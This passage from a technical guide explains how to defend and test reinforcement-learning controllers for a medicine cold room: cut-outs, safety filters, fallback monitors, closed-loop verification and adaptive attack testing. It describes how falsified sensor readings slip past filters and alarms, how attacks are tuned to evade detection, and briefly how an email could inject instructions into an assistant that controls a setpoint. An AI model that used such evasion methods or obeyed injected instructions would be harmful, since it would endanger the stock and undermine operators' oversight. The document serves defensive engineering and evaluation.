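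A similar thermostat in series with the compressor could stop it at 2.5 °C. This would protect the medicines from the attacker who wants them to freeze unnoticed, even if nobody detects the attack. Unlike the heater's cut-out, this thermostat should reset itself, because the room warms past 8 °C in about three hours if the compressor stays off.

A cut-out can't start a compressor that the controller has stopped. The owner needs another thermostat, wired in parallel with the controller's contact, to start the compressor at 6.5 °C. Together, these devices keep the room at roughly 2.5 to 6.5 °C whatever the model does, provided the compressor works and has power. The safety case specifies how reliable they have to be, as an integrity level.

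### Limits on setpoints and how fast they change

Clipping replaces a value outside an allowed range with the nearest value inside it. If the local controller clips the cold room's setpoint to between 4 and 5 °C, it changes a learned controller's setpoint of 12 °C to 5 °C. If the refrigeration fails at 5 °C, 103 minutes remain, which is still enough for an 80-minute response.

A rate limit restricts how far the setpoint can move in one step. Hedayat, Ziarati and Manganelli (2025), in *A Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning Framework for HVAC Optimization*, use a smooth version:

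$$a_t=a_{t-1}+R\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\hat a_t-a_{t-1}}{R}\right)$$

Here â_t is the requested setpoint, a_t is the one the equipment receives, and R is the largest change per step. With R = 0.1 K, a request to jump from 4 to 12 °C produces 4.1 °C, while a request for an extra 0.02 K goes through almost unchanged. The limit is a smooth function, so the controller can train with it in place.

Hedayat and colleagues built range and rate limits into the learned controller's neural network and reported about 98.6% fewer violations of physical constraints than without the limits. They measured this in their own simplified simulator, and the network enforces some of those constraints by construction, so the figure mainly confirms that the design works as intended. An owner should also set the limits in the local controller, where a fault in the learned controller can't remove them.

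A rate limit alone can only delay a large setpoint change. At 0.1 K every five minutes, the setpoint can still climb from 4 to 8 °C in three hours and 20 minutes. The limit also slows recovery, so it should apply only to moves away from 4 °C and let the setpoint return immediately.

*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) tested a limit of this kind in an occupied house in Indiana. For a month, a learned controller chose the heat pump's setpoint while separate software rejected any setpoint below 17 °C. The controller used 20.9% less energy than a constant setpoint, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.6% to 38.3%. The limit kept the house from getting dangerously cold but did not keep it comfortable. The residents reported discomfort three times, and on two of those occasions the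 setpoint and the room were both at 18 °C, above the limit.

Limits can also corrupt the data that a controller keeps learning from. If software changes a command to enforce a limit but the log records the original, the controller learns from an action that never happened. Mulayim and colleagues describe the same problem when commands are lost on the network, and recommend reading the setpoint back from the thermostat before using the data.

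### Replacing an action with the nearest permitted one

A fixed limit applies equally in every situation, even though keeping the compressor off for five minutes is harmless at 4 °C but not at 7.9 °C. A safety filter uses a model of the room to work out which actions are currently acceptable, then picks the one closest to the learned controller's choice.

Let u be the share of the next five minutes for which the compressor runs, and u_c the share that the learned controller chose. The filter solves

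$$\min_{0\le u\le 1}(u-u_c)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad 8-T'\ge 0.9\,(8-T),\qquad T'-2\ge 0.9\,(T-2)$$

$$T'=T+\frac{24-40u-T}{120}$$

T is the present temperature and T′ is the predicted temperature after five minutes. The prediction uses the earlier assumption that a compressor running continuously would cool the room to −16 °C. The number 120 is how many five-minute steps there are in the time constant. The two conditions let the temperature move at most a tenth of the remaining distance to either limit in one step, so it can approach a limit but not cross it. Engineers call this a control barrier function.

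| Room temperature | Permitted running time for the compressor |
|---|---|
| 2.5 °C | 0 to 69% |
| 4 °C | Any |
| 6 °C | Any |
| 7 °C | At least 13% |
| 7.5 °C | At least 26% |
| 8 °C | At least 40% |

If the learned controller turns the compressor off at 7.5 °C, the filter instead runs it for 79 seconds of the next five minutes. At 4 °C, the filter does not change the command.

Correcting a controller's actions is a stronger safeguard than penalising bad temperatures during training. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) points out that penalties give no hard guarantee at any given step. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a cooling controller that first imitated existing control and then had its actions corrected. It caused far fewer thermal violations than one that relied on penalties. *Optimal Management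 of Grid-Interactive Efficient Buildings via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly checks each heating and cooling action against an allowed region calculated from the building's physics.

All of these depend on the model being accurate. A delivery of warm stock or an open door would warm the cold room faster than T′ predicts, so a real filter needs limits somewhat narrower than 2 to 8 °C.

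### When the filter receives the false reading

The filter above also depends on T being correct. Suppose the room is at 7.5 °C and the attacker makes the sensor read 6 °C. The filter then permits any action, including turning the compressor off, and the room passes 8 °C in under 19 minutes. The filter keeps the reading, rather than the true temperature, between 2 and 8 °C, so the true temperature could be anywhere from 3.5 to 9.5 °C if the reading is 1.5 K too low, or from 0.5 to 6.5 °C if it is 1.5 K too high.

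Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, showed the same failure on a drone that an ordinary safety filter was supposed to keep inside a square. When the researchers held one position reading constant or scaled it down, the drone flew out of the square with the filter still running. On the real drone, shifting the reading by half the distance from the centre to the boundary had the same effect.

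Their solution is to assume that an attacker may have falsified any of the sensors, up to a certain number. For every group of sensors that could be the genuine ones, the software uses recent readings and commands to work out where the drone might be. The filter then permits only actions that are safe for all of those positions. With this filter, the drone returned to the square and stayed there under all four attacks tested. The test was fairly easy, though, because the researchers created the second sensor by copying the first, then altered one of the copies. Independent sensors would also have disagreed through ordinary error.

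If the cold room had two separately wired sensors, one reading 6 °C and the other 7.5 °C, the filter would have to satisfy its conditions for both readings. It would run the compressor at least 26% of the time, which is safe whichever sensor is wrong. If the sensors disagree more, there may be no setting that satisfies both sets of conditions. With readings of 1 and 9 °C, the compressor could run at most 28% of the time under the conditions for the lower reading, but would have to run at least 67% of the time under those for the higher one. Tan and colleagues had the drone stop moving when this happened. Their proof assumes that a permitted action always exists, which they say is hard to verify in general.

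The number of groups to check also grows quickly. Allowing for one false sensor out of eight means checking eight groups, but allowing for five out of 30 means checking 142,506. A single cold room wouldn't need that many checks, but the number could be a problem for a large chiller plant.

### Handing over to a fallback controller

The Simplex arrangement takes control away from the learned controller altogether, whereas a filter corrects one action at a time. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a high-performance controller that nobody has shown to be safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers originally used Simplex to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the safe controller doesn't have to do everything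 the learned one does. For the cold room, it can ignore electricity prices.

The monitor must hand control to the fallback controller while it can still prevent harm. Suppose the compressor must rest for ten minutes before restarting, and the monitor acts every five minutes. The room may warm for 15 minutes after the last safe reading, so the monitor must hand over by 7.6 °C. With a possible sensor error of 1.5 K, it must act on a reading of 6.1 °C. If the plant had a two-hour restart rule like BCOOLER's, the monitor would have to hand over at 4.3 °C even with a perfect sensor, and the normal half-degree temperature swing from the compressor's cycling would trigger it constantly. The owner would need to relax the rule for the fallback controller or choose a different design.

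An ordinary thermostat can serve as the fallback only if it doesn't use the falsified sensor. The fallback therefore needs its own sensor or a way to work without one. On the assumptions above, running the compressor exactly half the time balances the heat coming in and holds the room at 4 °C when its surroundings are at 24 °C. If the surroundings were at 19 °C, the room would fall only to about 3.4 °C during an 80-minute response. A timer can therefore control the cold room until a technician arrives, but not for a week, because in surroundings below 22 °C the room would eventually drop below 2 °C.

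### Google's and Trane's layered designs

Google's data centres are the best-known example of several such layers working together. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) lists eight safeguards. Each action is checked in the cloud as well as locally, and the system discards actions in which it has low confidence. If the AI violates a safety constraint, control passes automatically to a neutral state, and the transfer is smooth to avoid sudden changes. Operators can take over at any time, and conventional rules then run the plant.

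Google also kept the system within a narrower operating range than the plant allowed, giving up some savings. Even so, cooling efficiency improved by 12% at launch and by around 30% after nine months. These figures compare the plant with its own past performance, so other changes may have contributed. It is also unclear how far the result supports reinforcement learning in particular. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* doesn't count it because no public primary source establishes that the controller used reinforcement learning.

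The trials with Trane were better controlled. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* describes how BCOOLER and the existing controls ran the cooling system on alternate days for three months at each site, and how the researchers compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. The engineers had tuned the existing controls beforehand, which made further savings harder to achieve.

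BCOOLER had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the resulting measurements, such as water temperatures. It could guarantee the action constraints by never choosing a forbidden action, but for the measurement constraints it relied on predictions from ten neural networks. It rejected any action for which the average prediction plus one standard deviation was over the limit, so it was more cautious when the networks disagreed. The building's own control system could then change the action before passing it to the equipment. BCOOLER was automatically removed from control if it broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount, and only a person at Trane could switch it back on. It met the constraints about as often as the existing controls, and both sometimes broke them.

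These safeguards depend on accurate sensor readings. In one case, a chiller's own temperature sensor read 2 °F higher than the one in the shared supply pipe. BCOOLER learned to compensate by setting the chiller to 47 °F so that the supply would reach its limit of 45 °F. This saved energy and was correct if the supply sensor was accurate. If an attacker had made the supply sensor read too low, the same behaviour would have delivered water above the limit while every check passed. Neither Google nor Trane's partners report testing their safeguards against falsified readings.

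Newer deployments are mostly in data centres. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that a 2025 deployment by Zhan and colleagues saved 14 to 21% in a production data centre. Phaidra (2026), which sells learned cooling control, says its system cut temperature overshoots by 75 to 80% in tests that included CoreWeave's liquid-cooled servers, and that CoreWeave is extending the system across its fleet. A pilot in the United Arab Emirates will cover district cooling as well as data centres (WAM, *Ministry of Energy & Infrastructure, Khazna, Agility announce pilot*, 2026). Still, *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in production-scale data centres as in its early stages.

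### Verifying the controller and the building together

The certificates for single decisions do not cover what happens over a whole day. Closed-loop verification addresses this by looking for a range of temperatures that the room can never leave once it is inside.

For a simple enough controller, the temperature limits can be worked out by hand. Suppose a thermostat switches the compressor on above 4.5 °C and off below 3.5 °C, checks every five minutes, and has a reading that can be wrong by up to 1.5 K. If the true temperature is above 6 °C, the reading must be above 4.5 °C, so the compressor runs and the room cools. At 6 °C or below, the compressor might be off, but the room can warm by only 0.15 K before the next check, so it never gets above 6.15 °C. The same reasoning gives a minimum of 1.85 °C, which is too cold. Raising both switching points by half a degree gives a range of 2.35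 to 6.65 °C.

The calculation covers every possible sequence of false readings within 1.5 K, but it relies on a model of the room and would have to be redone if someone fitted a more powerful compressor.

A neural network needs more work, because the verifier has to bound its output for every reading in the range. Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, attempted this for a simulation of eight houses in Morocco, with a comfort range of 20 to 26 °C. Their method relies on Lipschitz constants. A Lipschitz constant is the most that an output can change for each unit of change in an input. If the next temperature is known for one recorded situation, the constants limit how different it can be in a nearby one:

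$$r=L_z\varepsilon_z+L_{\bar z}\varepsilon_{\bar z}+L_uL_\theta\,\varepsilon_x+L_w\varepsilon_w$$

Each ε is the distance to the nearest recorded situation. The four terms cover differences in room temperature, in other conditions such as occupancy, in the controller's response, and in outside disturbances. L_θ describes the neural network, and the other constants describe the building. The total, r, came to 0.997 °C. If every recorded next temperature is at least that far inside the comfort range, every nearby situation also leads to a temperature inside it, so the temperature stays in the range indefinitely. Ziadi and colleagues report a margin of 2.003 °C, which is half the width of the comfort range minus r.

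The guarantee is weaker than it sounds. They could calculate L_θ from the network, but they had to estimate the building's constants as the largest values seen in simulated data, and the true values may be larger. They also took each ε from the distances between recorded points. Those distances don't account for conditions far from every recorded point, where an attacker might push the building. The theorem also requires every recorded temperature to lie between about 21 and 25 °C, but they show only that temperatures stayed between 20 and 26 °C.

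The best-known results come from an earlier version of the certified controller. That version cut comfort violations by 67%, but at least one zone was still outside the comfort range 15.4% of the time. The team retrained it with almost all the weight on comfort before certifying it. The proof also assumes that every sensor reading is correct.

### Decision trees that an engineer can check

Another approach is to replace the neural network with something easier to inspect. An, Ding and Du did this for heating and cooling in *Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (2024). They started with a controller that used a learned model of the building to try 1,000 random sequences of setpoints and pick the best. Because the sequences were random, the controller could choose a heating setpoint of 15 °C on one run and 22 °C on another in identical conditions. They ran it repeatedly on typical situations, recorded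 its most frequent choice in each, and fitted a decision tree to those choices.

A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the room is above 21 °C, and ends at a leaf that gives the setpoint. Each leaf therefore covers a definite range of inputs, and a program can check every leaf. The tree for Pittsburgh had 599 leaves and the one for Tucson had 1,646.

An and colleagues proved that the setpoint is always below the room temperature when the room is too warm and always above it when the room is too cold. In the Tucson tree, 88 leaves failed the second test, and the program corrected them by changing their setpoints. The proof concerns only what the controller does, so it needs no model of the building, but it also doesn't show that the room will return to the comfort range.

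Whether the room stays comfortable depends on the building, so it could only be estimated. The learned building model predicted a comfortable temperature 15 minutes later in 94.6% of sampled situations for Pittsburgh and 95.1% for Tucson. If the 15-minute steps were independent, the chance of staying comfortable for five hours would be about a third. In simulations of a five-zone building in January, the trees nevertheless saved more energy than the neural-network controllers they replaced.

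If a decision tree controls the cold room, an engineer can check whether an electricity price or a weather forecast could ever turn the compressor off at 7 °C, and delete any branch that allows it. The tree takes about 0.2 ms per decision, so even a modest computer could run it. But a falsified temperature still leads to the wrong decision, and the proof doesn't rule this out because it covers only how the tree responds to the reading it receives.

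### Why no single state is safe everywhere

Google's system falls back to a "neutral state", which is reasonable for a plant with a single function, but a whole building has no such state. Even within the cold room, the heaters should go off while the compressor keeps running, so cutting all power would start the 134-minute countdown.

Whether it is safe to stop a ventilation fan depends on the fan and the situation. If a fire starts in an office, stopping the supply fan may keep fresh air from feeding the fire and smoke from spreading. But if an isolation room's extract fan stops while its supply fan keeps running, the room can lose its negative pressure almost at once.

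| Equipment | Sensible fallback | Why the opposite is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Defrost heaters | Off | They heat the stock and could start a fire |
| Cold-room compressor | Half the time, on a timer | Off warms the stock, always on freezes it |
| Supply fan in an office on fire | Usually off | It may feed the fire and spread smoke |
| Smoke-extract fan | On, under the fire panel | Smoke fills the escape route |
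| Isolation-room extract fan | On | Contaminated air reaches the corridor |
| Data-hall cooling | On, with servers shut down if it fails | The hall may overheat in minutes |

Where one fan serves both the office and the isolation room, a fire damper could close off the office's duct while the fan keeps running. If the ducts don't allow that, the fire engineer and the infection-control staff have to agree in advance which danger takes priority, because a monitor can't resolve that conflict during an emergency.

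The right fallback therefore depends on the function, and sometimes on the circumstances too. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a mobile robot that has several fallback controllers and selects among them while running. This lets the learned controller stay in charge under a wider range of conditions. In a building, however, selecting the fallback during operation gives attackers another target. If a network message reporting a fire is enough to stop a fan, an attacker can send that message. The fire signal should come from the fire panel over dedicated wiring.

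### Needless handovers and attackers who cause them

A cautious monitor will sometimes hand over control unnecessarily. If the cold room's monitor acts at 6.1 °C, a long delivery could trigger it. Time under the fallback also reduces savings. A learned controller that would save 10% if it ran all the time saves less than 7% if it runs only two-thirds of the time. In the Indiana house, failures of outside services and measurements interrupted the learned controller five times, for about seven days in total, and each failure took between half a day and two days of work to resolve.

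If control is handed straight back, the two controllers may alternate every few minutes and wear out the compressor. Jäger and colleagues list similar rapid switching, known as chattering, among the disadvantages that safety filters can have. The cold room's monitor could wait to return control until the temperature has been normal for a day and a person has approved. Some designs try to prevent the handover instead. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier version, Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller passes some information to the complex one so that fewer handovers are needed.

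Requiring approval makes it easier for an attacker to keep the learned controller out of use. Someone with a transmitter could shift the control sensor by 1 K, set off the two-sensor check after ten readings, and do it again the next night. If the fallback is sound, the owner only pays for some electricity and a technician's visit. The attack becomes dangerous when the fallback is weaker than the controller it replaces, perhaps because the timer suits only summer temperatures. The owner should check that the fallback is safe on the coldest night of the year with a delivery half unloaded.

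## Testing the defended system

The cold room now has a learned controller, a setpoint limit, a safety filter, a two-sensor check, cut-outs and a fallback controller. Parts that work individually may still fail in combination, for example if the restart rule that protects the compressor delays the switch to the fallback controller. The owner should test the whole system, starting with cheap tests that put no medicines at risk.

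### Five stages of testing

| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show | Result that stops the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Whether small false inputs change its decisions | Whether those changes do any harm | A false price or weather forecast turns the compressor off at 7 °C |
| Closed loop in simulation | How far the room's temperature moves over hours | Errors in the simulator, wiring or timing | The room passes 2.5 or 7.5 °C under an attack in the threat model |
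| Real controllers, simulated room | Delays, command priorities and handovers | How the real room and plant respond | A handover fails or takes longer than planned |
| Live room, model only advising | How the model copes with real readings, and how often it raises false alarms | What its own actions would do | Too many false alarms for staff to handle, or readings outside the range used in training |
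| Limited live operation | The whole system working together | Rare weather, rare faults and unknown attacks | An independent limit has to act when nobody is testing it |

To test the model alone, a tester feeds recorded situations to the neural network and searches for false inputs that change its decision. Each search takes seconds, so the tester can cover thousands of situations.

The closed-loop simulation runs the attack, the controller and the room together. The tester should leave out the independent cut-outs at this stage, because they would hide failures in the software. The stopping limits of 2.5 and 7.5 °C leave a margin of half a degree for simulator error.

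Tests should also vary the timing of the attack. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) attacked learned controllers for simulated robots at every step, for half of each run, or only occasionally. Early or frequent attacks did the most harm. Attacks on a controller's internal estimates, such as its prediction of future reward, could be as damaging as attacks aimed directly at its actions. These controllers worked from camera images, so the size of the effect may differ in a building.

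For the next stage, the tester connects the real local controller to a computer that simulates the room. The computer produces the voltage that the thermometer would produce, and the controller's compressor signal goes back into the simulation. This can reveal a wrong BACnet priority or a forgotten restart delay. But the hardware runs in real time, so 10,000 simulated nights would take 27 years. The tester therefore has to pick the few attacks that did the most damage in the earlier simulation.

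When the model only advises, the old controls still run the room, so the tester can add a false offset to the model's copy of the readings without any risk to the stock. This works well for testing a detector but poorly for testing a learned controller. The old controls keep the room near 4 °C, so the test doesn't show how the learned controller would respond to the results of its own mistakes.

Limited live operation should begin with bottles of water in place of the medicines, because an empty room would change temperature faster and give misleading results. With staff present, the tester can then add the 1.5 K offset to the live reading, and warm the sensing element of each cut-out to check that the cut-out trips.

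A few months of live operation without incident are weak evidence of security. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that a system that fails once in a billion random trials has less than a 0.1% chance of failing in a million of them. An attacker would look for that one failure, so the tester has to look for it too.

If a test fails and the owner retrains the model, testing should restart from the first stage. If only the wiring changes, the owner needs to repeat only the stages that use real equipment.

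### Building an attack on the whole defence

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) explain how they circumvented the 13 published defences that NIST mentions. Almost all the defences' inventors had already tried adaptive attacks, but they had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the inventors' failed attacks.

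For the cold room, the tester begins by writing down everything between the false reading and the medicines, including the filter, the two-sensor check and the fallback. The attack has to get past all of it at once:

$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_N}\;\max_t\;\max\left(T_t-8,\;2-T_t\right)\quad\text{subject to}\quad|\delta_t|\le 1.5,\quad S_t<5$$

Here δ_t is the false offset in minute t, T_t is the room's true temperature and S_t is the larger of the two cumulative sums in the two-sensor check. The quantity being maximised is how many degrees the room's temperature goes beyond either limit, which is negative while the temperature stays within them.

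Tramèr and colleagues found that many evaluations failed because the attack maximised an objective that did not correspond to success. The number of changed compressor decisions would be as poor an objective here as the number of changed actions was in CityLearn. In the formula above, by contrast, a higher value always means a more extreme temperature.

The compressor and the alarm are difficult to test with gradients because both are either on or off. A tiny change in the reading usually has no effect on them, so the gradient is zero. The usual solution is to calculate the result with the real on/off rule and the gradient with a smooth approximation of it. If part of the defence is random, the tester averages the gradient over several runs.

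The best attack to try first is the simplest, a constant offset of 0.5 K. Against an ordinary thermostat, it brings the coldest moments to about 3 °C, which is close to the lowest temperature any undetected attack can reach over a whole night. If a search against the thermostat finds only attacks that do less harm than the constant offset, the search is faulty. Once the search passes that test, the tester can use it on the learned controller, where a result well below 3 °C would point to a weakness in the controller.

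The tester should also run a search without the condition on S_t, because an attacker may want to set off the alarm if the fallback controller is easier to defeat than the learned one.

*Building Intelligence with Layered Defense Using Security-Constrained Optimization and Security Risk Detection* (Sun, 2024), from a project funded by the US Department of Energy, describes a simulated attack of this kind on a building. The attacker intercepts messages and plans ahead to waste electricity, treating the building's fault-detection rules as constraints and keeping the rooms comfortable so that nobody complains. The attack raised power use by up to 55% without triggering a fault alarm. A tester who had only falsified readings at random would probably have set off the alarms and concluded that the rules worked.

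Randomness in a defence makes testing harder and can help an attacker who keeps trying, according to *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023). If a randomised defence has an independent 90% chance of stopping each attack, an attacker who tries once a night for 30 nights has about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. Randomised smoothing has less of this problem because it combines the results from many noisy copies of the input before each decision.

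### Signs of a misleading result

An attack may fail because the defence is good or because the tester made a mistake. Carlini and colleagues list several checks that help tell the two apart.

| Warning sign | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Random noise does as much damage as the optimised attack | The search is not finding useful changes |
| A many-step attack does no better than a single-step one | The steps are too large, or they follow a misleading gradient |
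| Doubling the number of steps still increases the damage | The search stopped too early |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | The defence hides its gradients without being more robust |
| A larger budget does less damage | The search is faulty |

Two of these checks are easy to confuse. One is that an attack with many steps should do more damage than an attack with one step. The other is that the damage should eventually level off as steps are added. Carlini and colleagues say that, on images, levelling off usually takes 100 to 1,000 steps for a white-box attack and may take more than 100,000 queries for a black-box attack.

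Black-box attacks should do worse than white-box attacks because a white-box attacker has the same information and more. When they do better, the usual cause is gradient masking, in which harmful changes to the input still exist but the gradient no longer points towards them. A controller that outputs only "on" or "off" can cause this by accident.

In Chung and Zhang's voltage-control experiment, projected gradient descent reduced the reward less than the single-step attack did, which is a warning sign. Projected gradient descent may have targeted something other than the reward, or a stronger attack on the reward may exist, in which case the robust controllers' good results are less certain.

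An attack with an unlimited budget should always succeed. If the simulated cold room survives even when the attacker can report any temperature, the tester should remove the defences one at a time until the attack works. This also shows which defence was stopping the attack. For example, a cut-out might be saving the medicines every time while the adversarial training contributes nothing.

Software can automate some of these checks. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a tool that screens models before the main evaluation, partly by comparing white-box with black-box results. But Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single strategy would have beaten all 13 defences. The owner should probably pay someone other than the supplier to design these attacks.

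The tester should also count the nights on which at least one attack succeeds, instead of counting each attack's successes separately. If two attacks each spoil the stock on 10 of 100 simulated nights, the failure rate is 10% only if both succeed on the same 10 nights. If all 20 nights are different, an attacker who picks the better attack each night succeeds on 20% of the simulated nights.

### How much robustness to expect

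Image classification results give a rough idea of what robust training can achieve after years of work. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests every model with the same set of strong attacks. In late 2020, its best model correctly classified 65.87% of attacked pictures from a standard collection of small photographs, where the attacks could change each pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best accuracy under attack has since risen to 75.28%. That model classifies 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. All 98 robust models average 53.44% under attack. On ImageNet, a collection of larger and more varied photographs, 30 robust models averaged 46.69% under attacks with half the budget. They were also 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures than ordinary models of the same design.

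These figures may even be too high, because a standard set of attacks is not designed for any particular defence. They also don't apply directly to a building controller, which might have 31 inputs, compared with 3,072 for a small colour photograph. But a supplier who reports near-perfect robustness from adversarial training alone should have to explain how the test was done.

Language-model assistants are harder to evaluate than image classifiers. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that research on language-model security may go another decade without meaningful progress. Researchers testing an image classifier can limit how much an attack changes the image and count the wrong labels. An attacker can write anything to a language model, human attackers still beat automated searches, and researchers often disagree about whether an answer was harmful. Companies also update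 their models without announcing it, so a test result may not apply to the model running a few months later.

Buildings avoid part of this difficulty because the owner can check the controller's log to establish whether an email made the assistant change the cold room's setpoint. Rando and colleagues also accept that prompt injection often has a clear goal. The other problems remain, so the owner should record which model version was tested, ask the supplier to announce updates and repeat the tests after each one.

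### Measuring harm, cost and alarms

As with the controller alone, the tester should report the time outside each limit and the most extreme temperature, preferably measured among the medicines. Multiplying the time by the number of degrees outside the limit gives degree-minutes, which make attacks easier to compare but can't replace the other two figures. An hour at 1 °C and ten minutes at −4 °C both come to 60 degree-minutes below the 2 °C limit, but only the second is below freezing.

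Testers should compare energy use with and without each defence in similar weather, so that the owner can see how much the defence adds to energy use on an ordinary day.

Equipment wear is easy to overlook. With the thermostat switching at 3.5 and 4.5 °C, the cold room's compressor starts about 24 times a day. An attack that raised this to 72 could wear the compressor out while the temperature stayed within its permitted range, but counting the starts would reveal the attack.

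The useful figures for a detector are the share of attacks it misses and the number of false alarms per day. An alarm that comes too late should count as a miss. With the refrigeration off, for example, the 80-minute response has to begin within the first 54 minutes.

### Scores that flatter a detector

Many studies of time-series detectors use a point-adjusted score, which counts every moment of an attack as detected if the detector raises an alarm at any point during it. They do this because one alarm is enough to alert an operator, but it also rewards detectors for long attacks that they almost entirely missed.

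Suppose a recording covers one day, with 600 minutes of attack and 840 minutes of normal operation. A useless detector ignores the readings and raises an alarm at random in 1% of minutes. On average, it would raise about six alarms during the attack and eight during normal operation.

| Score | Attack minutes counted as detected | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 of 600 | 8 | 0.02 |
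| Point-adjusted | 600 of 600 | 8 | 0.99 |

The random detector gets an almost perfect point-adjusted score. In the cold room, it would have only a 42% chance of raising an alarm in the first 54 minutes and would produce about 14 false alarms in a day without attacks. A buyer who receives a point-adjusted score should ask for the alarm times and recalculate.

Splitting the data at random into training and test sets causes a different error. This common method works for unrelated photographs, but readings taken a minute apart are almost the same. With the refrigeration off, the cold room warms by only about 0.03 K a minute. If 80% of the minutes go into the training set at random, 96% of the test minutes will have at least one immediate neighbour in it. A detector can then score well by memorising these neighbours, which would not work on next month's readings. If the training data includes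 labelled attacks, parts of the same attack will also appear in both sets.

The tester should instead train on an earlier period and test on a later one, without splitting any attack between them. A gap between the periods also helps. Two days is enough, because only 5% of a temperature disturbance in the cold room remains after 30 hours, or three time constants. The test period should include a season that is missing from the training period, because the detector will eventually have to work in one.

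### Simulators and test beds

Controllers are trained in simulators mostly because learning in a real building takes too long. *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* (Manjavacas, Campoy-Nieves and colleagues, 2022) cites findings that a controller learning in a real building takes 20 to 50 days to become acceptable. The mistakes it would make during that time would be unacceptable in a cold room full of medicines.

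They ran experiments on a five-zone office and a two-zone data centre in Sinergym, a free framework that connects learned controllers to EnergyPlus, a widely used simulator of buildings and their equipment. Sinergym lets the tester change the weather, the available actions and the reward. CityLearn, which provided the battery results described earlier, is better suited to energy storage and the electricity grid than to refrigeration.

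BOPTEST (building optimisation testing) provides test buildings and standard performance measures for comparing controllers fairly. Wang, Mahdavi and colleagues (2025), in *An environment-adaptive SAC-based HVAC control of single-zone residential and office buildings*, used two of its cases, a house in winter and an office in hot weather. They warn against using BOPTEST's measures as the training reward because the measures depend on details of each test building, such as the number and size of its zones, so a controller trained on them may not suit other buildings. In the house, their controller did better than two trained this way.

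For a single cold room, the one-line equation used to calculate the time to harm may be an adequate simulator. The owner can check it by switching off the refrigeration for half an hour. If the time constant is 10 hours, the room should warm by just under 1 K. If it warms by 1.9 K, the time constant is 5 hours and the owner has half as much time to respond as planned.

None of these simulators reproduces the building's network. Sun describes a test bench that does, using real BACnet and KNX devices. The team used it to eavesdrop on messages, intercept them and inject false ones. One detector looked for unusual intervals between KNX messages. The team also showed that an attacker could move a ventilation damper from the internet. A bench like this can test whether false messages get through, but it needs a simulated or real room to show how they affect the temperature.

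Many of the detector results in earlier sections came from SWaT, the water-treatment testbed, partly because it has recordings of real attacks on real equipment. But buildings behave differently. A tank fills steadily until it overflows if its inlet is open and its outlet is shut, while a room's temperature changes more and more slowly as it approaches equilibrium. A treatment plant repeats much the same cycle, with valves that have to respond within seconds, whereas a building's readings also depend on the weather, deliveries and whether someone has left a door open.

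Building operation also changes with the seasons. The recordings from WADI, the related water-distribution testbed, contain only about two weeks of normal operation, which in a building might not include a hot day. A detector developed for a water plant would therefore probably raise more false alarms in a building, and its recall would fall once someone raised the threshold to reduce them. SWaT is useful for ruling out weak detectors, but the owner can't use it to estimate a detector's recall in the building.

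### A learned controller on a hot day

Few studies include tests in a real building. Guo, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Designing reinforcement learning algorithms for building HVAC control*, cite a 2020 survey in which only about 11% of studies did. They ran their own experiment in FLEXLAB, a test facility at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. They fitted out a 60 m² room as an office, used heated mannequins in place of people, and injected carbon dioxide to imitate breathing.

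The learned controller chose among four combinations of damper position and chilled-water temperature every 15 minutes. It was trained in a simulator calibrated with measurements from the same facility. The researchers ran it for nine days and a conventional controller for 22. On mild days, the learned controller used an estimated 16.8% less energy than the conventional one, mainly by cooling the room with outdoor air.

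The controller had hardly any advantage on hot days. On one of them, it started the morning with the warmer chilled water to save energy. As the day got hotter, this water could no longer cool the room enough, but the controller did not switch to the colder setting. After an hour, a separate safety program had to make the switch.

Guo and colleagues are not sure why this happened. The controller had trained on only four selected days, which may not have included enough hot weather. Once the room was too warm, the air returning to the cooling coil was warmer too, so the coil had to do even more cooling. The simulator had probably rarely or never produced that situation. Training was also unstable, so the controller may not have learned the best response even to familiar conditions.

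The simulator was fairly accurate overall, with a typical room temperature error of 0.54 °C and equipment errors averaging less than 10%. This did not prevent the failure, because average accuracy depends mostly on ordinary days. The failure also happened without anyone attacking the controller. An attacker would have reason to look for such a gap in the training and push the building towards it.

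The cold room's owner should therefore run the model in advisory mode through the hottest week of the year before giving it control in summer, and should treat readings outside the training range as a reason to stop. An override with a one-hour delay would also be too slow. If the controller wrongly turned off the refrigeration, the delay would leave 74 of the 134 minutes, and the response needs 80.

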